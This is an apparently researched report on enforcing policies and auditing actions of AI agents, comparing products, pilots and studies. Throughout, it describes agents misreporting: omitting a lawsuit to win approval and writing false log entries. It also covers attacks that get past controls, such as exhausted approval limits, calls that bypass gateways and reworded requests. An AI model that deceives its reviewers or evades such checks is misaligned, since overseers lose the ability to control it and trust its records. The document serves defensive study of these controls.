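Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised agent that repeatedly asks for approval. Without a monitor, it eventually got a severe action approved in every run. They then limited the number of requests per task, and the software automatically denied any beyond the limit. The agent got a severe action through in 73% of runs with a limit of four requests and in 17% with a limit of one. When there was no attack, the stricter limit reduced the share of tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

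When the task-permission monitor was also present, no severe action got through, with or without a limit. Sending only the most dangerous actions to a reviewer added no protection because the monitor had already blocked them. It was more useful to review ordinary permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted data, which reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale and required about 0.6 approval requests per harmless task.

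All of these figures depend on assumptions about reviewers, since no real people took part. The argument for a limit still holds because it follows from the arithmetic of repeated requests. But an attacker could use hidden instructions to exhaust the allowance with pointless requests, so that the software refuses the one the user needs. The study excludes attacks that only stop an agent from working.

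### Detectors made of models

Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) looks for attacks instead of restricting the agent's actions. A small classifier, PromptGuard 2, scans text for attempts to manipulate the model. A second component, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's reasoning has strayed from the user's goal. A third looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes.

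According to The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), PromptGuard 2 cut attack success from 17.6% to 7.5% in Meta's tests on AgentDojo, and AlignmentCheck alone cut it to 2.9%. Using both cut it to 1.75%, but useful work fell to 42.7%.

Detectors like these are easy to add, because nobody has to list the permitted actions for each task. They can also flag suspicious content in an action that the policy allows. In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment, the detector and marked text stopped all 156 attacks on the larger model, including the false pressure reports that the monitor let through.

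A low average success rate still puts no firm limit on what a determined attacker can do. If each attempt has an independent 1.75% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 40 attempts. For this reason, Willison argues that detecting 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. Results also vary between models. With the smaller Qwen model, the detector and marked text let through 10% of attacks and reduced completed tasks from 50% to 37%. An attacker who could choose the best of the tested attacks and try ten times would have succeeded on an estimated 38% of tasks.

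None of these attacks were designed to fool the detector, so the perfect result with the larger model may not hold against attacks that are. Meta describes LlamaFirewall as a "final layer of defense", and a detector seems most useful as an addition to enforced permissions. Using both stopped every attack on both Qwen models, but the smaller model completed only 44% of its tasks, compared with 71% with the permissions alone.

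### Checking a value against physics

Another way to catch a permitted but harmful action is to compare it with something the attacker can't change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for agents that schedule machine maintenance. These agents use sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left, then decide how urgently it needs work. An estimate of three cycles for a healthy engine can come from an approved source and go to an approved tool, so checks on permissions and sources would accept it and the company would replace a good engine.

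ConfGuard relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life can't rise, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If an engine had about 80 cycles left five cycles ago, it should have about 75 now. If the new estimate is 3, which is too steep a fall, or 120, which is a rise, the software sends the decision to a person. It compares each estimate with several earlier ones that passed the check, so one bad value has little effect.

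A check against a fixed range of plausible values would miss the more dangerous attack. If a failing engine has 10 cycles left and an attacker raises the estimate to 75, the new value is normal for an engine of that type, and only the engine's own history shows that it is wrong.

A second check guards against hidden instructions in maintenance documents. Fixed rules calculate the urgency from the sensor estimate, and ConfGuard rejects the agent's decision if it doesn't match. The calculation doesn't use the documents, so their text can't change the result.

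On 10,196 test samples from simulated aircraft engines, the history check reduced the share of healthy engines a hidden attacker could affect from 52.9% to 4.6%. For attempts to hide a failing engine, the figure fell from 15.1% to zero. The check also sent 2.7% of normal samples to a person. In tests with Qwen3-14B as the agent, hidden instructions never changed the urgency, compared with 29% of cases with a defended prompt. The second check guarantees this result by rejecting any urgency that differs from the fixed rules. Attacks on the sensor data still succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 54% with the defended prompt.

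ConfGuard protects only the work order's urgency. Arunkumar and colleagues report that their system doesn't stop an attacker who leaves the urgency correct and corrupts another part of the order. An attacker can also trigger the alarm deliberately, so that people have to make the decisions the agent was supposed to handle.

A similar check might have caught the false pressure report, if software could compare the report's claim with a reliable sensor. Software could check an invoice against the company's own purchase order and delivery record. Many permitted actions have no such reference. For example, if an agent leaves an important warning out of its summary of a supplier's email, the software may have nothing independent to compare the summary with.

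## Products and pilots in use

Amazon sells a policy check for agents as a cloud service, and Microsoft offers one as free software. IBM, a Canadian bank and a US particle accelerator have published accounts of systems they built. These systems place the check at different points, and where they place it largely determines what it can catch.

### A refund through Amazon's gateway

AWS previewed a policy service for AgentCore, its platform for running agents, in December 2025 and made the service generally available on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026). A company connects its tools to a gateway, a server that receives agents' tool calls and forwards them. It also attaches a policy engine to the gateway.

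Suppose a customer-service agent tries to refund 450:

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway along with a signed login token.
2. The gateway takes the caller's identity from the token, and the tool and the amount from the call.
3. The policy engine evaluates the call. The sample policy in AWS's *Policy integration* permits a refund if the token belongs to the user `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500, so this one passes.
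4. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool. If the amount were 700, no policy would permit the call, and the tool would never receive it.
5. The engine records its decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

The sample policy checks only the username and the amount, so it would also permit a refund of 450 on an order worth 20.

Cedar policies can't take earlier calls into account, but the service also accepts policies in a second language, Dogwood, which can. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood policy can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total under a budget. Dogwood policies track calls only within one session, so, like FORGE, the service can't enforce a retailer's daily refund limit unless the total is stored elsewhere.

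Dogwood policies can also use a score from an outside service, such as an estimate of how likely a prompt is to be an attack. The policy compares the score with a fixed threshold, but if a model produces the score, the decision is only as predictable as the model.

An auditor has to check the mode as well as the rules, because a policy attached to the gateway might not be enforced. In log-only mode, the engine records what it would have decided and lets the calls through. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* quotes the AWS console's advice to try this mode first, "to avoid unintended denials". Administrators can also set a single policy to log-only while the others stay active. AWS explains that such a policy neither blocks nor permits anything. A log-only ban on large refunds therefore doesn't stop them, and a call that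 only a log-only policy permits stays blocked.

### Actions that never reach the gateway

AWS promises to check every action that goes through the gateway. An agent can also act outside the gateway, such as by running a function in its own program, entering a shell command, sending a web request directly or using a tool server that a developer connected directly. The policy engine never receives these actions, so it can't block or log them.

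A company can close some of these routes by making the refund system accept calls only from the gateway and by keeping the system's password from the agent. This is Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, and the customer has to meet it because AWS can't know what else the agent can reach.

*guardscope* (2026) offers a way to measure the gap by comparing what a control checked with what a sensor in the operating system recorded. It lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight ways of arranging an agent and its controls. It reports a trade-off between how many paths a control covers and how much it can inspect. A gateway can read the amount of a refund but misses shell commands. A control in the operating system catches the commands but would have difficulty distinguishing a refund of 450 from one of 700, since both appear as encrypted messages to the same server.

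### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as a public preview on 2 April 2026. Developers usually install it inside the agent's program. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that the toolkit attaches to the points where common agent frameworks let other code run, such as LangChain's callback handlers.

When the model writes the call for the 450 refund, the framework passes it to the toolkit before running the function. The toolkit identifies the agent by a cryptographic key, compares the call with the company's rules, and allows it, denies it or asks for approval. It then records the decision in a log whose entries are chained together. If the agent finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the toolkit also scans the tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspects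 the tools' responses.

Calls that the framework doesn't pass to the toolkit go unchecked, as with AWS's gateway. Running the check inside the agent's program adds another weakness. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a compromised agent, or any other code with access to the running program, can change the policies, skip the check or call the tools directly. AgentKernel is a rival design, but the argument is sound. The risk is small for an agent that can only choose from a few fixed tools, but serious for one that can run its own Python code in the same program. The toolkit can also run as a separate gateway, as it did in the *guardscope* study.

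The toolkit checks each call separately, so unlike FORGE it can't block a leak that takes two permitted steps. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* lists rules about sequences of calls as future work. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* adds that the toolkit doesn't detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning.

These admissions are useful, but they fit poorly with Microsoft's claim at launch that this was the first toolkit to address all ten of the main agent risks listed by OWASP, a security organisation. The first risk on the list is goal hijacking, where an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. The toolkit aims to counter this with a classifier of the agent's intent, but Microsoft gives no figures for how often it works.

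### Where 26.67% and 0.00% come from

Microsoft's introductory page for the project, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, reports a violation rate "in red-team testing" of 26.67% for safety rules in a prompt and 0.00% for the toolkit. Microsoft's *Benchmark* documents the source of both figures, a small test in the project's code repository.

The test has 60 written requests. Fifteen are plainly harmful commands, such as deleting a database table. Another 15 are attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and 15 use a pretext such as an emergency or an order from the chief technology officer. The last 15 are legitimate. The prompt-based system let through 12 of the 45 requests it should have refused (26.67%).

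However, that system was apparently not a language model. According to the documentation, it "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", and its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds, whereas Microsoft gives 200 to 2,000 milliseconds for a real model call. The documentation also says that the simulation catches about 80% of the direct commands and about 30% of the attempts to talk it out of its rules. Those rates would mean about 13 or 14 misses before counting any of the pretexts, which is more than the 12 reported.

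The 26.67% figure therefore comes from a program written to stand in for a model and is no evidence of how often real models break rules. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* nevertheless presents it as the result of "relying on the model to follow rules".

The zero follows from the design of the test. The toolkit's rules allowed only database queries that read data (SQL's `SELECT` command) and file access inside one folder. The forbidden requests asked for things such as deletions, changes and system commands, while the legitimate ones asked for reading, so the rules already separated the two groups. A perfect score shows that the code applies its rules, which is worth checking, but it doesn't show how the toolkit handles requests the rule writer didn't anticipate, such as a `SELECT` query that fetches every employee's salary.

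Wu and Gong's experiment better supports Microsoft's broader point that a prompt is not a security boundary. In their experiment, real models often broke company rules that were in their prompt.

### How fast the check is

Microsoft advertises a delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), run on an ordinary Windows computer, the policy check alone met this target easily:

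| What runs | Median delay | 99% of actions took at most |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.009 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Policy check, trust score, privilege check and audit log | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms |

The toolkit exceeds the advertised limit when the other parts are switched on, mostly because of the time it takes to write the log. But even 0.416 milliseconds is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

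The test ran inside one program, with no network or disk access. A company that runs the toolkit as a gateway, or looks up a customer's refund total before each decision, will wait longer. When a refund needs a manager's approval, waiting for that approval may well be the slowest step.

### Who uses Microsoft's tools

*Agent Governance Toolkit*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends a limited trial of the toolkit. Rubinlake found no production deployments it could cite. It also mentions an independent analysis that published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit's checks, and advises companies to assume these bypasses work until they have tested their own version.

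In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification, a common format for placing checks at five points: the agent's input, the model call, stored state, tool execution and output. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) names KPMG and Zscaler as customers and quotes an IBM executive praising the specification, but it gives no results from any of the three companies. The announcement calls the controls deterministic, but the controls it lists include language models used as judges.

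Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of a company's agents. Registration puts an agent on a list, so the figure doesn't show how many of those agents have a policy engine checking their calls.

### CUGA's five controls

IBM's CUGA is an open-source agent for office work with five kinds of policy. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* calls all of them enforcement, but two only change what the model reads:

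| Control | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | Before the agent starts | Ends the run |
| Playbook | During planning | Adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt |
| Tool Guide | Before the agent uses its tools | Adds advice to the tools' descriptions |
| Tool Approval | After the agent has written code, before the code runs | Pauses until a person agrees |
| Output Formatter | At the end | Changes the form of the answer |

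In IBM's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard ends the run before the agent receives the request. The researchers then consider an attacker who gets past the guard by rewording the request. The agent writes code to delete the database, but Tool Approval finds the dangerous tool in the code and pauses for a person's approval. Tool Approval is harder to evade because it checks what the agent is about to do rather than how the user worded the request. An administrator can also set it to approve automatically, without human review.

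The researchers tested CUGA on 27 health-insurance tasks and 26 back-office tasks. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the policies raised the success rate from 75% to 100% on the insurance tasks and from 49% to 82% on the back-office tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 81% to 96% and from 50% to 69%, respectively.

Judging by the back-office tasks, these gains seem to have come largely from giving the agent better information. One policy listed what the agent could not do, so the agent declined impossible questions instead of guessing. Another listed services known to fail, and a third was an instruction to combine several sources when counting. The policies corrected failures on the same 26 tasks that the researchers used for scoring, so new tasks might benefit less. The paper doesn't report how many forbidden actions the controls stopped or how much permitted work they blocked.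 It describes a demonstration and two benchmarks but no customer results.

### STAGE at a bank

The Canadian bank BMO Financial Group is piloting a system called STAGE internally. Luo, Chen and colleagues describe its principle in *STAGE* (2026) as "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control".

Before any case arrives, a model helps turn the bank's written procedure into a graph of small tasks. People then review the graph and freeze it. Each task includes only the part of the policy it needs, a few tools, and a fixed format for its result. When a case runs, the model performs one task at a time. Ordinary software checks the format of the result, saves the facts for later tasks, and moves to the next step the graph allows.

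The researchers compared STAGE with a single agent that received the whole policy and managed the procedure itself. They also tested two weakened versions of STAGE. One gave the model the whole policy at every step, and the other let the model choose the next step. The table shows the share of cases in which each system succeeded in all three attempts. "Disputes" are 50 synthetic cases based on the bank's dispute procedure, and "telephone support" comes from τ²-bench.

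| Cases and model | Single agent | STAGE with the whole policy at every step | STAGE with the model choosing the next step | Full STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 64% | 84% | 96% |
| Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 16% | 34% | 90% |
| Telephone support, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 70% | 45% | 92.5% |
| Telephone support, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 72.5% |

With Haiku, the graph and its fixed order brought no improvement when the model still had to read the whole policy at every step. Part of STAGE's benefit therefore comes from giving the model less of the policy to read at each step, which a company could try even without strict enforcement. The fixed order also matters, since every result was lower when the model chose the next step.

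On the longest disputes, the researchers also counted runs that reached the right outcome, completed every required operation and attempted nothing forbidden. This measure is close to the safe success rate but stricter in one respect, because even a blocked attempt counts as a failure. STAGE met this standard in 70% to 91% of runs, depending on the model. The single agent never met it with any of the three models, although it completed 46% to 70% of the required operations on average.

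STAGE did less well at checking pay slips for fraud. The share of cases that succeeded in all three attempts rose from 18–28% to 63–82%. A bank would still need people to check these decisions.

All the bank's test cases were synthetic, and Luo and colleagues report no results from the pilot. They used relatively cheap models, and most combinations of model and task cost more with STAGE than without it. They didn't measure how much work it takes to build a graph or update it when a policy changes. They acknowledge that a mistake in the graph would make the software enforce the wrong procedure every time, and that a model can misjudge a case and still follow a permitted route.

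### Osprey at a particle accelerator

The clearest published case of live use is in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that produces bright X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the framework behind the assistant that the operators there use.

Osprey writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. Operators can turn on a planning mode in which they approve, edit or reject the steps. Analyses that only read data can run without approval, but every step that controls the machine needs a person's explicit consent.

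In the paper's example, an operator asks for an experiment on the insertion devices, which are sets of magnets with an adjustable gap that make the beam emit X-rays. The assistant has to find the largest and smallest gaps recorded over three days, move each device through that range and back, and measure the beam's height along the way. It finds the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, retrieves the recorded gaps, and writes a Python script that moves the magnets in 30 steps and measures the beam five times at each. The beam stayed stable, as expected. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several hours to prepare and run such an experiment.

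The researchers describe the run as autonomous, although the machine steps required approval. Whoever approves them has to judge a script a model has just written. Reading it carefully may use up part of the time saved, but an expert who skips that is relying on the software's safe operating limits.

This example shows that the assistant worked on a real accelerator at least once. The paper doesn't report how many procedures the assistant has run, how many plans operators rejected or how often something went wrong. Osprey's other example, a tutorial about underperforming wind turbines, uses invented data.

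### Should software control the process, the plan or the call?

Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, compared six approaches in August 2026. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* includes a useful test. A company limits each transaction to $1,000, and an agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000. The main approaches would treat this differently:

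| What the software controls | Five transfers of $1,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The business process | The software accepts only one payment per invoice | People have to design the process in advance |
| The agent's plan | All five transfers appear in the plan before the first one runs | The agent may depart from the plan |
| The individual call | Each transfer passes | A single call doesn't reveal the purpose |

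Established vendors of business process software favour the first approach. It attaches the limit to the invoice number, so it doesn't depend on understanding the agent's plan. But two invoices for the same purchase would presumably still get through.

Checking the plan gives the agent more freedom, and Forrester thinks this approach has the best chance of becoming a common standard. Some vendors go further and have their own platform write the plan, so the agent only carries out approved steps. Forrester objects that an agent that can't plan is "a glorified function call", so the customer loses the ability it paid for. This objection is fair for research or troubleshooting but weak for paying invoices.

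A large practical advantage of checking calls is that a company can control what a purchased agent does to the company's own systems, even if it cannot see the agent's plan, prompt or code. Checking calls can also catch more than the table suggests if the software keeps a record of earlier calls. A running total of the kind AWS now offers would stop the second transfer, as long as the limit applied to the total and the agent made all five in the same session.

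It would not help with another of Forrester's tests, in which five agents each contact the same customer on a day when company policy allows one contact. Each agent obeys its own limit, so the software needs a record that all of them share.

Of the remaining two approaches, one limits what each agent's identity can access, and the other monitors a run for unusual behaviour and stops it if needed. Forrester concludes that no vendor covers everything and recommends combining controls on access with controls on plans or behaviour. This analyst's assessment names no vendors and reports no product trials, so it is more useful for preparing questions to ask vendors than as evidence of which approach works best.

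### The figures makers leave out

Makers' documents are good evidence that a feature exists, and can show how fast it runs if they describe the method. They rarely report how many violations a check missed, how much legitimate work it blocked, or what happened when outsiders tested it.

Osprey, CUGA and Microsoft's toolkit all use approval gates, which require a person to approve some risky actions, but their published accounts don't include approval rates or decision times. An approval rate alone would be hard to interpret. If 2 of 100 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and someone who approves everything approves 100%. To distinguish them, a company would have to insert harmful requests and count how many were approved.

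An agent can also mislead a careful reviewer by leaving out facts. In another of Forrester's tests, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier. It mentions the supplier's low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager approves, and the log shows that the approval gate worked.

Academic work has similar gaps. *Agentao* (2026) presents another governed framework but acknowledges that it did not measure how accurately the framework enforces permissions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that researchers usually introduce enforcement systems alongside their own benchmarks. The paper's own tests of gates on τ²-bench found no significant effect.

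Publishing a check's rates of missed attacks and false alarms can change how useful it looks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks from AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At those rates, if 10 of a company's 1,000 runs were successful attacks, the rules would flag about 7 attacks and 290 harmless runs, so staff would examine roughly 42 alarms for each attack they found.

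## What audit trails can show

POLARIS, Agentic Redux and the AWS and Microsoft products all keep some form of audit trail. How much a trail proves depends on what it contains, who wrote it and where the company keeps it.

### What the record has to contain

An outsider needs eight things to reconstruct one decision. The table lists them for the 12,400 invoice, with invented names and times, assuming that a manager approved the payment.

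| Part of the record | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Request | Supplier's email with a scan attached, 3 March, 09:12, and a copy of the scan |
| Plan | Read, validate, look up terms, settle approval, pay |
| Policy version | Payment policy, version 7 |
| Facts used | Total 12,400, read from the scan; limit 10,000, from the vendor table at 09:13; no approval attached |
| Verdict | Escalate at 09:13; allow at 11:40, after the approval |
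| Approver | D. Okafor, signed approval of 12,400 to this vendor's account, 11:40 |
| Action | `send_payment(vendor_118, 12400)` |
| Result | Bank accepted the transfer, with its reference number |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for every action. It adds the versions of the agent's code and tools and, if one agent works for another, which agent made the request. The record also includes the text the approver saw, which would help in a case like Forrester's, where an agent left a lawsuit out of its request for approval.

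*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy depends on a field the log never records, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many other entries it has. Logs also need to record failed attempts. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. A log with only the final email would make it look as if nothing had been blocked.

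### A three-entry hash chain

A complete record is of little use if somebody can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a different code. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it. With made-up, shortened hashes, the invoice's log might look like this:

```
1. 12,400 is over the limit, no approval: escalate
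   hash of entry 1                  = 3f9a
2. Okafor approves 12,400 to vendor 118
   hash of 3f9a and entry 2         = b27c
3. Paid 12,400 to vendor 118
   hash of b27c and entry 3         = 61de
```

Suppose somebody later replaces Okafor's name with another manager's. The hash of entry 2 changes from b27c to 90f1 and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. But an intruder who can edit the whole log can also replace b27c with 90f1 there and recalculate the last hash, which becomes 4ac8. The altered chain then passes every internal check. The company can detect the change only if it stored the original last hash, 61de, somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. It also needs that stored hash to detect the deletion of the last entry, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

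Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log of 10,000 synthetic events. Checking the chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last entry. These tests presumably left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a careful intruder would recompute them. When the researchers built a second, internally consistent history, checking the chain alone never detected it, but comparing it with hashes stored on a public blockchain always did.

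An intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the company last stored a hash. At one event per second, storing a hash after every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of events exposed. The researchers project that doing this on a cheap blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider write-once storage enough for internal audits and recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. Separate storage helps less if the same people control it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator runs within its own systems still requires trust in the operator.

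A chain also makes it awkward to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) handles this by keeping the sensitive details outside the hashed text and hashing only a fingerprint of them. The company can erase the details later and the chain still verifies. After the erasure, the auditor can still confirm that a decision took place, but can no longer check it against the invoice.

### Records that were false from the start

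A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable, but it doesn't show whether the log is complete or accurate. The chain will still be valid if the agent pays an invoice and the software never logs the payment, or if the software logs an approval that nobody gave.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs, although 14 of the logs left out the model's reply and the other 14 included a sentence the model never wrote.

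Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. With one model, such rejections occurred in 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or for one other.

Careful reading was not a reliable way to detect altered records. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records were genuine. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones.

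Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. The researchers logged the agent's traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed, using software the agent couldn't control. They looked for events that appeared in only one of the two records. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations. It found no false additions in 84 unaltered records, and the omissions it reported in 15 of them were real gaps in SWE-agent's records. In an earlier test that allowed only the exceptions named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 genuine records, so it probably needs some tuning for each log format.

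None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. But a company already has a second record of its payments, its bank statement. An auditor can look for payments missing from the agent's log and for logged payments the bank never made. The auditor can use a second record to check only what its writer observed independently. If the software misreads the total as 2,400 and pays that amount, the log and the bank statement will match, and the auditor can find the mistake only by checking the scan.

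### Replaying the checks and replaying the model

An auditor can test a recorded verdict by running the same check again. The check is deterministic, so the result should be identical if the company has kept the code, the policy version and the facts used originally. Using current facts can change the result. If the company has since raised the vendor's limit to 15,000, a replay with today's vendor table will allow the payment without approval, although the original check correctly escalated it. Replaying POLARIS's anomaly check would require the vendor's past amounts as they stood when the check first ran, since the system updates them after each invoice.

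Tallam reports that a small implementation of the five-plane design could reconstruct its decisions in every trial, but did not test it with a live agent. An exact replay shows that the software applied its rule consistently, but not that the facts it relied on were true.

An auditor can't confirm or refute the log by rerunning the model. The model may write a different plan from the same email, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model version used originally. The log therefore has to store the plan the model wrote at the time. An auditor can then rerun the type checks on that plan without using the model.

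### Why the model's explanation is weaker evidence

Many systems, including POLARIS, also store the model's stated reasons. The model under audit can write "I confirmed the manager's approval" whether or not an approval exists. The signed approval and the policy engine's verdict are better evidence because the auditor can check the signature and rerun the rule.

Readers easily overlook the difference between an agent's own account and independent evidence. Dai and colleagues had three models explain what went wrong in coding runs and quote their evidence. The models overstated the share of their quotations that had support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. In the runs with an invented sentence, one model quoted it as the agent's own report all 14 times when asked only what had happened.

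Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may contain private information, and that a provider's contract may forbid storing it. A company that keeps the reasoning can use it as a source of leads. For example, if the model wrote that a supplier was on an approved list, the auditor knows to check that list.

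### Acting on the log while the agent runs

Some systems use the log to stop agents as well as review them. Pathak and Jain (April 2026) tested one such system in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Telemetry is data that software sends about its own activity. Every agent operation produces a signed record, and a policy engine checks the records against 25 rules. Other software then allows the activity, raises an alert, flags the activity, redirects it or isolates the agent.

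The researchers tested this on five agents that processed online orders containing the personal data of EU citizens. They ran 500 operations ten times, with 25 deliberate violations in each run, such as moving data out of the EU or using it without consent.

| System | Violations prevented | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry with enforcement | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
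| Checks on each agent separately (NeMo Guardrails) | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Cedar | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Dashboard only | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The advantage plausibly comes from tracking data as it passes between agents. Separate checks on each agent can miss that a customer's details have passed from an order agent through a shipping agent to an analytics agent in the US. But the other systems didn't receive data on where information came from, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done with it.

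The reported prevention rates also have problems. No whole number of prevented violations out of 250 gives 98.3%. The researchers report a higher rate, 99.7%, on a more realistic set of 12,000 traces. The roughly 37 violations missed in that set are 0.3% of all the traces, so the calculation seems to count harmless traces as prevented violations. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, 37 misses would mean a prevention rate of about 94%.

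The timing matters most for payments. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation was complete. But the median time from the end of an operation to enforcement was 127 milliseconds, which is too late to prevent that operation. Perhaps "operation" sometimes means a longer process that included the logged step, but they don't explain this.

If the logged operation is a bank transfer, the money has left by the time enforcement begins. The system can then revoke the agent's access to its tools, which might prevent a second payment, but it can't reverse the first. A faster response wouldn't help, because it would still begin after the transfer. Irreversible actions have to be checked before they run. Even the slower gateway in the comparison, at 340 milliseconds, would be better able to stop a transfer, because it holds each call until the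 check is complete.

Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Pathak and Jain's system also checks for missing records. A statistical model learns the usual sequence of events and raises an alarm when a sequence deviates from it. It detected 92.3% of omissions and mostly missed those involving unfamiliar retries and fallbacks. The method is useful when no second record exists, but it can't establish that a log is complete.

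### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act imposes the main legal duty to keep such records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends on how a system is used, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that pays suppliers probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the times of use and the people who verified a match. For other systems it doesn't mention policy versions, approvals or verdicts, and it doesn't require hash chains for any system.

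Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use the systems have the same minimum under Article 26, according to the security vendor FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026). Six months may be too short for an invoice dispute that surfaces in the annual accounts.

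These duties don't apply yet. The whole Act was originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

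Two standards are meant to fill in the details. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will set out common capabilities and an information model for logging, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes prEN 18229-1 as its European counterpart. Both were still awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

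US standards work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST is preparing guidelines that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including planned guidelines for single agents and for multi-agent systems. Its July 2026 draft on public documentation covers only datasets and models, so, as Zhao points out, it has no defined place for approval gates and execution policies.

The IETF, an international body that writes internet standards, published a draft on agent identity in September 2026. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but according to Zhao, the minimum fields include the requested action and not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent a payment, but not to whom. The draft creates no legal duty and may still change.

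### From a log to an audit

A log provides material for an audit, in which someone tests a specific claim against the records. The audit is independent only if the examiner doesn't answer to the people running the agent.

The claim "A manager approves every large payment" is too vague to test. Zhao requires four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the invoice agent, the claim might become, "For every payment above a vendor's limit that the agent sent in March, the approval system holds an earlier approval from a manager for the same vendor and amount." To test this, the auditor would need the agent's log, the approval system's log and the bank statement.

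Zhao's method allows three verdicts. Applied to this claim, it would give:

| What the auditor finds | Verdict on the March claim |
|---|---|
| The agent paid 12,400 over the limit, and the complete approval log has no approval for it | Contradicted |
| Every other payment matches an approval, but the approval log for one payment was lost | Undecidable |
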